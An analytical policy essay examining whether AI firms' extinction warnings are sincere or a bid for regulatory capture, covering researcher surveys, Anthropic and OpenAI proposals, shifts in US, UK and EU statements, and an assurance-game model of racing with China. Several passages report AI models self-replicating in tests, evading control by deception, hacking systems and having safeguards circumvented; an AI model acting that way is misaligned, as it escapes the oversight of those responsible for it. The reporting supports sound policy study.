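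Matt Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, worries most about who drafts the law. He accuses executives of engineering a "slow-motion panic" just before a share sale that would make many of the people issuing the warnings rich. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's centre for testing AI models, made a narrower criticism. He told the Associated Press that the companies were promising to set their own auditing terms and pick their own evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight from that centre (Los Angeles Times).

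### Who else is worried?

In October, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replied to such accusations in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He argued that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first claim he relies mainly on a survey of 1,580 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Over half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although AI Impacts' previous round had 2,778 respondents.

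Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in December 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the average answer was 18.3%, and the median rose to 10% from 5% a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, which 1,489 people answered, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

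With a response rate this low, the result depends on who chose to reply. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as their colleagues, the true share giving at least 10% would be about 26% instead of 51%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers of the 2023 round kept the topic out of their invitations and paid participants, and 15% replied, compared with 4% for a rival survey. The peer-reviewed paper on that round, co-written by Korzekwa, reports that most groups responded at similar rates. But the organisers could compare respondents with non-respondents only on facts they could look up, which did not include how worried people were.

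The results also depend on wording. Someone who expects machines to take power from people without killing them would count as worried in this survey. In the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the share giving at least 10% ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on how the question was put. Answers about timing varied even more. In the 2024 round, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but even odds that every occupation could be automated only by 2098. A 56-year gap between two such similar questions is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact figure for extinction.

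Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of an earlier round, and another survey that used an open question did get a very different result. Asked what worried them most about AI, only about 3% of researchers mentioned existential risk (Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about misuse. In a small Cybernews survey in October 2026, over four in ten of the 103 researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, but malicious use was the most common choice for the main danger of the next decade (Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*).

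None of this evidence fully supports Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned". Grace's sample probably included too few researchers from the leading firms, because those firms now publish less at the venues she drew on. The open-ended survey found the same share in academia and industry, which supports his claim, but that share was tiny.

Alexander's individual examples also need qualifying. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who puts the chance of disaster between 10% and 50%, worked for Google until 2023, when he left to give such warnings, so he wasn't always an outsider. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, is a better example. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). The third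 pioneer on Alexander's list, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and is not worried.

People who give up money to issue a warning are more convincing than people who are paid while they issue it. Alexander says Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million of equity when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. In an interview for the non-profit Palisade Research, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her (SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). Palisade admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that they are not representative.

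Even on a cautious reading, the surveys show that many researchers who do not work for Anthropic or OpenAI are worried, so it is hard to believe that the firms invented the danger to sell products. They could still profit from it, as Yandle's bootleggers profited from the Baptists' sincere sermons.

### What Amodei said before he led a company

Alexander has better evidence about Amodei himself. According to a 62-page record of a discussion in October 2013, Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risk from superintelligence, debated how to deal with it. Amodei was not working in technology then, and Anthropic did not exist until 2021. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which developers would neglect safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate instead.

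Amodei can't have adopted a belief in 2013 to protect a company he founded eight years later. He might have stopped believing it since, but nobody has produced evidence that he did. Altman's warning also predates his AI company, but by much less time. In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

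The same history reflects less well on Greg Brockman, who signed OpenAI's November essay with Altman. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* article about Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on ethics. Hedley suggested a coalition of labs to avert a "catastrophic" arms race, and he remembers that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. This is one man's recollection, and Brockman may have been frightened as well as ambitious, or may have become frightened later. But it means the argument from early statements has to be made separately for each executive.

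It also doesn't show whether a particular rule is fair. Amodei's views in 2013 don't show whether a revenue threshold he proposed in 2026 is in the right place. Sincerity might even make a biased proposal more likely. A chief executive who believes his company is the most careful in the industry will find it easy to believe that a rule which keeps it ahead also makes the world safer.

### Would it be a good plot?

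If the warnings are a bid for rules that burden rivals, they have already had a consequence that no AI company would want. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, and Casar promoted it the evening Amodei published his November essay (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

Share prices also offer little support for the claim that warnings about AI attract investors. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the essay, but the essay also said that Anthropic was replacing outside software with programs it had built with Claude's help. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day as investors noticed this passage. Investors who bought Anthropic because of the essay may have been impressed by this ordinary commercial claim. In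 September, when the alarm was loudest, Altman said it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public at that point.

Still, this is the weakest of Alexander's arguments. Companies sometimes pursue foolish strategies, and regulatory capture does not require a grand plan. An executive could give an honest warning in public while his lobbyists quietly asked for a definition that excluded the firm's own products.

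### Who would pay under the firms' proposals?

Anthropic answers the charge of regulatory capture by pointing to exemptions for smaller developers in the bills it has supported. A spokesperson also told the Associated Press that Anthropic had been calling for regulation for several years, while OpenAI's Liz Bourgeois pointed to her company's pause in training. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. thezvi agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says it does not always do so.

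The exemptions are easier to check than the motives.

| Proposal | Who must comply | Main duties | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Firms that volunteer | None that bind | Firms taking part would be exempt |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Developers that pass tests of both computing power and size | Audits and regular risk reports; government can block a model | Congress may override them only with a law at least as strict |
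| Anthropic, November 2026 | Developers at or near the frontier | Similar, plus embedded evaluators and a 60 to 90 day wait | States may go further in many areas |

Anthropic's June plan would cover a developer only if it trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). A typical start-up would be exempt, so Sacks's objection to this plan fails for the smallest firms.

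The argument still applies to medium-sized firms. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a firm that has just reached $500 million, but only 0.1% for one with $50 billion. A well-funded challenger might also pass the research threshold before it had any revenue, and so bear the burden just as it became a serious competitor.

Anthropic wants to review the thresholds every year and eventually replace the computing-power test with one based on what a model can do, because dangerous models will become cheaper to train. This makes sense for safety, but a small firm with a dangerous model would still escape the rules if the revenue and research tests stayed. If those tests were dropped, the firm would have to pay for the audits, and Sacks's objection would apply again. The November essay describes the firms it would cover by how advanced their models are.

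Some parts of the plans would mainly burden Anthropic and its closest competitors. The 60 to 90 day wait applies to models much more capable than earlier ones, so a developer further behind could presumably keep working. Amodei also wants firms to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even when they have followed the rules. A company looking for protection would be more likely to offer to comply in exchange for immunity.

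The position on state laws supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (June 2025), Brennan, Kak and Myers West warned that the industry would write a weak federal law and use it to stop states from passing stronger ones. They recalled that tech companies had gone from resisting facial recognition rules to supporting weak ones, and that Washington state then passed a law, backed by Microsoft, that made audits optional. Their immediate target was Amodei's call for a federal transparency standard, which he had made while opposing a ten-year ban on state laws (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). His later proposals are stricter than they feared and leave states more room. However, complying with many different state laws is another fixed cost, which large firms can bear more easily.

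OpenAI's 2025 proposal fits their warning much better. It would have removed state rules without putting anything binding in their place, so the burden would have fallen on the people exposed to the risk. The November 2026 essay does not name a law, so nobody can work out who would be burdened.

Stoller's complaint that firms write their own rules applies most strongly to the voluntary measures of September. Anthropic's June plan would require an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that firms could not choose a lenient one. Anthropic wrote that plan, but Congress can judge the text and could keep the assignment system while changing the thresholds.

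Anthropic would profit from some parts of its plan and lose from others. The profit does not make its warning false, just as DuPont's profit from the ban on CFCs did not make the warnings about CFCs false.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The claim of distraction is one of the few parts of this dispute that researchers have tested with experiments. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three, run in 2024 with hypotheses registered in advance and 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they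 would matter.

The extinction headlines did raise concern about extinction. On a five-point scale, participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall:

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
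| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occurred (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure in the table, +0.18, is clearly distinguishable from chance after Hoes and Gilardi's correction for testing many hypotheses at once, and it counts against the distraction theory. The best evidence for the theory is the drop of 0.42 in perceived impact, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the correction (P = 0.051) and did not reappear in the third, larger experiment. Participants in every group of that experiment also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

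This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence against Kayser-Bril's accusation, which is about politicians. Survey participants can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a parliament has limited time, and debating rogue superintelligence leaves less of it for discrimination. The experiments also measured reactions to a single reading, so they can't show what three years of such coverage might do. On the other hand, Kayser-Bril describes a sequence of events in Brussels but doesn't prove that one caused the next. The final AI Act included both rules on discrimination-prone uses such as hiring and extra duties for the most powerful models.

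Kokotajlo, by contrast, told the Associated Press that the firms' talk was dissipating the political will to address catastrophic risk itself. He thinks the danger is greater than the firms' proposals imply, so some of the firms' critics are more worried about it than the firms are.

### What internal evidence would settle

The 1988 Exxon memo recommended emphasising uncertainty. No equivalent from an AI company is public, such as a message in which an executive who privately thought the chance of extinction was negligible suggested talking about it to impress investors or to keep lawmakers away from present harms.

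Public testimony suggests that the warnings are sincere. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September after working there and at OpenAI, wrote that they were "not a marketing stunt". He said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear (Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026)). Evan Hubinger, who still works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10% (Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026)). If Coxon is right, these executives and researchers have been understating their concern in public. But he did not name them, and he wants development to pause, so his account would need support from their own messages or from colleagues who disagree with him about a pause.

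Investigators would need different documents to test the charge of regulatory capture. They could check Sacks's claim about Anthropic's lobbyists against the lobbyists' instructions, the amendments they requested and the bills they tried to stop. Earlier drafts of the June plan would show whether anyone had considered thresholds other than $500 million and $1 billion, and why Anthropic chose those. An estimate of what each version would cost Meta or a new entrant would look bad, but a company might prepare one for innocent reasons, such as answering a senator's question. It would be much more damaging if someone had read the estimate and then moved the threshold to cover a competitor.

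## How did Western governments' statements about AI risk change from 2023 to 2026?

Governments have changed what they say publicly about AI risk more sharply than most firms have, but governments also change leaders. A president's disagreement with his predecessor doesn't show that either misrepresented his beliefs. Identifying possible misrepresentation therefore requires separating what a government said from who said it and what the speaker stood to gain.

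### Shared alarm in 2023

On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen quoted the one-sentence extinction warning that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed in May. ANSA (2023) reported that she attributed it to developers, academics and experts, and proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel. The EU's AI Act was then in its final negotiations, and Mangin, in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative*, reported that she urged lawmakers to adopt it as soon as possible. The extinction warning helped her case for the law, but nothing suggests that she doubted the warning.

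On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that described AI's potential for "both promise and peril". It required developers of the most powerful new models to give the government their safety test results, and it defined these models to include ones that could evade human control by deception. Reporting test results was a small burden for American firms, so Biden risked little of their lead in AI by requiring it.

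Days later, 28 countries and the EU signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was more guarded about the odds in *The World Must Act Now On AI* (2023), which placed loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and noted that some experts thought it would never happen. He wanted Britain to lead on AI safety without rushing to regulate. At the summit he said that binding requirements would probably be necessary eventually, but that governments should first learn from testing (The Independent's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models*). Like Biden, he could sound worried without asking firms to do much about safety.

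### Optimism in 2025

In February 2025, three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He also rebuked Europe, warning that "excessive" regulation could cripple the industry (Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025)). The United States had a lead over China to protect, and its companies faced new duties under the AI Act. But Vance was stating a priority and did not estimate the danger.

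The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration, which about 60 countries, including China, supported. The American refusal was consistent with Vance's speech. The British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security. A government that thought AI was harmless would be unlikely to make that complaint, but it was also convenient for Britain, which wanted good relations with Trump.

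Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. In a speech, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and said that the institute's scientists were studying how AI could undermine human control (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). The government announced the new name together with an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow, and Kyle promised in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change" (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*).

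Some commentators saw the new name as a retreat from catastrophic risk. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* disagreed. It described the change as mostly an attempt to please Trump, but said that dropping bias and free speech left the institute focused on the most extreme dangers. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said it still took the possibility of losing control of AI seriously.

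The lack of a law is stronger evidence of a retreat than the name. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and Kyle said in February 2025 that he would make their voluntary testing agreements compulsory. By December the government had still not introduced a bill. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an article in LabourList, blamed the delay on competing priorities. A government can be sincerely worried about AI and still put other bills first, but the delay shows how much this one was prepared to act on that worry.

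In Brussels, von der Leyen stayed in office but shifted her emphasis towards investment, taking a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI to the Paris summit. In May 2025 she said that AI might approach human reasoning the following year, whereas officials had once assumed this would happen around 2050. The shorter timeline gave her no obvious reason to worry less about the risks. In July the EU published a code of practice for the most advanced models, which still listed loss of control among the risks that developers should assess.

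Trump's AI Action Plan, published the same month as *Winning the Race*, was also mixed. Most of it concerned faster development, data centres and exports. It also acknowledged that developers poorly understood how their systems worked, and called for research on controlling them and for government tests of national security risks. In all three places, official documents kept more of the concern of 2023 than the leaders' speeches did.

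### From "hoax" to an accord

By May 2026 the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules with some similarities to Britain's approach, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The administration blocked two Anthropic models in June. By August it was asking leading labs to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, under a framework it did not plan to publish (Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*).

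In September, however, when a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, he said he had none and that his concern was losing to China (Sanger and Volz, *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*). On 14 September he called an AI takeover a "hoax", but in the same posts he took credit for controlling other dangers from AI. He claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing harm (Los Angeles Times, *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*, 2026).

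Trump also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy" (ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026)). His question implies that strict regulation would ruin the big labs, whereas Sacks's charge of regulatory capture implies that they would profit from it. Both men were casting doubt on the same warnings, but their arguments contradict each other if applied to the same rules.

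The president had a lot at stake. Shares slipped that morning because slower AI development could reduce demand for chips and data centres. Basu (2026) adds in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own and demands for safety as an attempt to deny him his place in history.

Fifteen days later, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company committed itself to four layers of control:

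1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outsider assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outsider.

The companies also promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and accepted that it might make sense to make the steps law later (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026)). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). It sets no common testing method and no government-appointed auditor (Business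 Standard's *US AI accord*), so two companies could both comply after very different audits.

The accord is weak evidence that Trump had changed his mind. He could think a takeover was impossible and still want companies to prevent hacking, and signing required almost nothing of him. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The same day, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allowed, because he thought the old name had a branding problem. In *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI*, Huo (2026) thought he was trying to convince an increasingly worried public that AI was good for it.

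Axios reported on 24 October that White House officials and members of Congress were tired of executives who kept predicting catastrophe instead of explaining AI's benefits. According to a summary by Report (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency, they complained that companies alternated between promising prosperity and predicting apocalypse, and that this fed public panic. Officials could object to causing panic whether or not they believed the warnings. Politicians also accused Anthropic of withholding information about incidents that had affected government websites, so they wanted more disclosure as well as less public alarm.

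In November, Trump's AI task force discussed how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, after incidents such as July's attack on Hugging Face. Its vice-chair, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, described progress on standards for developers to report safety incidents, but the administration announced no compulsory reporting (IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*). The meeting shows that officials were taking autonomous attacks seriously, which is compatible with Trump's belief that machines will not take over the world but hard to reconcile with his claim that "all other things bad" about AI are a hoax too.

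### Britain's change of tone

Andy Burnham, who became British prime minister in July 2026, was cautious at first. Before his September speech to the United Nations, he said he wanted a "sweet spot" between being a "doom monger" and embracing AI without more safeguards, and that he would assure Trump of this. More than 20 countries had backed a Finnish-led call for compulsory testing before release, but Britain had not signed. Darren Jones, a former minister, suggested this was partly because Britain had special access to American models through its institute (Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). If so, sounding more worried than Washington could have put that access at risk.

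On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain would chair the group. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and public confidence that AI serves good ends.

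Burnham also had a reason to exaggerate. A global pact would give Britain a leading role and put much of the burden on American and Chinese developers. But he had new evidence, including a letter from his own institute and signs that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the ministry that pays pensions and benefits. He also said the outlook was not "all doom" and repeated the institute's statement that it was "highly uncertain" (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

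### Telling the explanations apart

A calmer public statement can have several causes, and each would leave different traces.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Understated concern | The same leader gives a higher estimate in private |
| Sincere change of view | Private papers show the same change, after new evidence or advice |
| Change of government | The new leader held the calmer view before taking office, while officials' assessments stayed much the same |
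| Wish to calm the public | Leaders reassure voters while telling hospitals or banks to prepare for trouble |

The last two can overlap with the first, since a leader may hide his own fears to prevent a panic.

The difference between the Biden and Trump administrations' statements mainly reflects the change of government. Since then Trump has been fairly consistent in his remarks to reporters, a conference and the United Nations, and no public evidence shows that he is more worried in private. An industry source told the Los Angeles Times that it was unclear whether Trump understood the technology, and that his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was among the advisers most concerned about it (*'It's going to be fine'* (2026)). If that is accurate, the administration is divided, and its reassuring tone reflects the views of the president and most of his officials.

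Von der Leyen is a better case for further investigation because the statements all came from one person. Her emphasis changed as her aim shifted from passing a law in 2023 to attracting investment in 2025. Internal Commission papers could show whether her own estimate of the risk also changed. In Britain, Kyle's rejection of "doomsayers" looks like selective emphasis because the work on loss of control continued, but he mentioned that work in the same speech.

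### When official testers sound more worried

Britain's institute has published enough to set beside the politicians' words.

| | Institute's findings | Political statement |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Success in self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years; testers got round every model's safeguards | UK AI minister: evidence will help "unlock" AI's benefits for growth |
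| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview showed exceptional ability to carry out cyberattacks | UK ministers: company boards must prepare for a changing threat |
| November 2026 | AI's abilities could outrun human control; no reliable evidence that today's safety methods will be enough | Burnham: a dangerous tipping point. Trump, in September: a hoax |

Within Britain, the gap between the government's message and its AI Security Institute's findings was widest in December 2025. In its press release, the government praised "huge strides" in safeguards and did not include self-replication among its four headline findings (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). But the institute published its full report, in which it played down the self-replication result itself, saying that models were unlikely to succeed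 at replicating in real conditions and that it had no evidence of any trying to do so spontaneously (Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*). In April, it also stressed that it had tested Claude Mythos Preview under controlled conditions, with explicit instructions and access (Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*).

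Such tests measure what a model can do when someone asks it to. A leader's forecast that a takeover will not happen also depends on what models will try to do and whether people can stop them. The leader could accept every result in the table and still believe the forecast, but could not reasonably claim that the warnings come only from companies with products to sell.

The institute is not completely independent of those companies, however. In its November letter, it drew partly on figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, many of them based on the firms' own internal estimates, and acknowledged that shortages of computing power or data could slow progress (Inc. Russia). If the firms exaggerated how much of their research AI was doing, the institute may have repeated the exaggeration in good faith. It could also hope for a larger budget if ministers were frightened. But it has also reported good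 news, such as a rise from minutes to several hours in the time its testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules.

Nobody outside the US government can make the same comparison for the United States. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation still tests models, but in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments (Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* puts the centre's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration may have wanted to keep details of cyber weaknesses from attackers, or to avoid contradicting its own optimistic statements. The unpublished assessments would show what the centre had told officials before Trump called the danger a hoax, but not whether he believed it.

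## How is the claim that rivals ignore AI risk used to justify racing?

A government can admit that AI is dangerous and still reject safety measures by saying its rival doesn't care about the danger and would exploit any restraint. David Sacks came close to this argument in January 2025, when he defended Trump's decision to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. He said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same" (Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). Evidence about AI itself can't refute such a claim, because it is about what people in Beijing believe and would do.

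### How much trust does restraint need?

Suppose the United States and China each choose between holding back and racing. The table shows their payoffs, using invented figures, with the American payoff first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side prefers to hold back if it is sure that the other will too. If p is the probability that China holds back, the United States can expect

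holding back: 4p

racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

and holding back is better only if p is above two thirds.

Suppose a presidential adviser privately puts p at 80%. If he reports that estimate, the president holds back, with an expected payoff of 3.2 rather than the 2.8 from racing. If he reports 50%, arguing that Chinese leaders don't take the danger seriously, holding back appears to be worth 2.0 and racing 2.5, so the president races. The adviser hasn't lied about how dangerous AI is. By his private estimate, he has lowered his country's expected payoff by 0.4, but he may still gain personally if he invests in companies that profit from a race.

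The trust that restraint requires depends on all four payoffs:

minimum p = (M − A) ÷ [(B − R) + (M − A)]

where B is the payoff if both hold back, R if one races alone, M if both race, and A if one holds back alone.

| Payoffs | Minimum probability that the rival holds back |
|---|---|
| As in the first table | 67% |
| Mutual racing is more dangerous and pays 1 | 50% |
| Any racing is more dangerous: 1 if both race, 2 if one does | 33% |
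| Holding back alone is disastrous and pays −4 | 86% |

The more a government fears a race, the less it needs to trust its rival before holding back. If the president already fears AI, an adviser who wants to race has to portray the rival as less trustworthy or exaggerate the consequences of losing. In the last row, even an honest report of 80% would lead the president to race.

A rival's attitude to AI risk would make no difference if racing were better whatever the rival did. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that advocates of a race to AGI (AI that matches the most competent people at all mental tasks) believe racing is better in either case. Their first table gives racing alone a payoff of 4 and mutual restraint a payoff of 3. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because a race would make nuclear war more likely and leave less time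 for safety research. They also lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because the loser could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres.

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But on those figures racing is still never worse than restraint, because the payoffs are equal if the rival holds back and racing has the higher payoff if it doesn't. Their argument therefore also depends on cooperation having its own benefits and on one side's restraint making the other's more likely. If cooperation raised the payoff from mutual restraint to 4, restraint would be better whenever p was above 50%.

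### How mistrust confirms itself

The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled this problem in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his model, states don't know whether the other side is trustworthy, meaning that it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Two trustworthy states can still come into conflict if either trusts the other too little, and each will then see the other's behaviour as a sign of bad intentions.

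Suppose China is 90% sure that the United States is trustworthy. It thinks a trustworthy United States would race out of fear one time in five, and an untrustworthy one would always race. It therefore puts the chance of American restraint at 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, which is just enough for China to hold back. Then the president acts on the adviser's false report and races. China had put the chance that the United States was trustworthy but would race out of fear at 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, and the chance that it was untrustworthy at 10%. Its trust therefore falls to 18/28, or 64%, and it now puts the chance of American restraint next time at 0.64 × 0.8, or 51%. That is too low for China to hold back, so it races too, which lets the adviser claim that his report was accurate.

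Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly warn that racing could be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it may persuade a rival that mutual restraint was never possible.

But mistrust is sometimes justified. Kydd argues that seeing a conflict should make us more confident that the states involved are untrustworthy. He also concludes that most of the mistrust at the start of the Cold War was justified, because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy. His theory explains how a false claim about China could become self-fulfilling, but only evidence about China can show whether the claim is false.

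### Who has invoked China, and for what?

American politicians and executives have cited competition with China in arguments about AI since at least 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Most of the examples below come from Transformer's account.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, to US intelligence officials | China has started an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in public money for OpenAI |
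| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, to the Senate | Limits on uses such as facial recognition would leave America behind | Looser rules after a privacy scandal |
| 2024 | A website funded by Andreessen Horowitz | SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill |
| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, in a newspaper advertisement | "America Must Win the AI War" | A five-point plan to win the race |
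| March 2025 | OpenAI, in a submission that mentions China over 30 times | American AI must prevail over Chinese AI | Faster data centre construction; looser copyright rules |
| 2025 | American Edge Project, funded by Meta | Uncoordinated state laws would let China surge ahead | Fewer state AI laws |
| May 2026 | President Trump | The United States must keep its lead over China | Postponing an order on AI |

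These speakers talked about China's strength or ambition and left listeners to conclude that it would not hold back. None of them claimed that China ignores catastrophic risk. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that American policymakers are told there is little discussion of risk in China and little intention to regulate.

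Fear of China winning the AI race can support opposite policies. Dario Amodei has warned that China could overtake America economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first, and he concludes that Washington should restrict chip sales to China. Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

Altman's 2017 claim looks the most like a misreport. According to Transformer, one of the officials later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", though this is only the official's judgement of Altman's motive.

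Biden's most senior officials seem to have privately believed that the United States was in an AI race with China, whether or not they were right. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with these officials came back to China, and that they had calculated every move to keep China from winning.

The argument can work against even a light burden on developers. On 21 May 2026, Trump postponed an order that would have created a voluntary process for developers to consult the government before releasing advanced models. He did so hours before the signing ceremony, saying he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026) repeats a Semafor report that Elon Musk, Zuckerberg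 and Sacks had pushed for the delay.

Less than two weeks later, the White House issued an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess new models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). China had not visibly changed its attitude to AI risk in the meantime. Trump never specified what he disliked in the first version, so he may have won changes to the text, but the lead over China can't have been a decisive objection to every kind of review.

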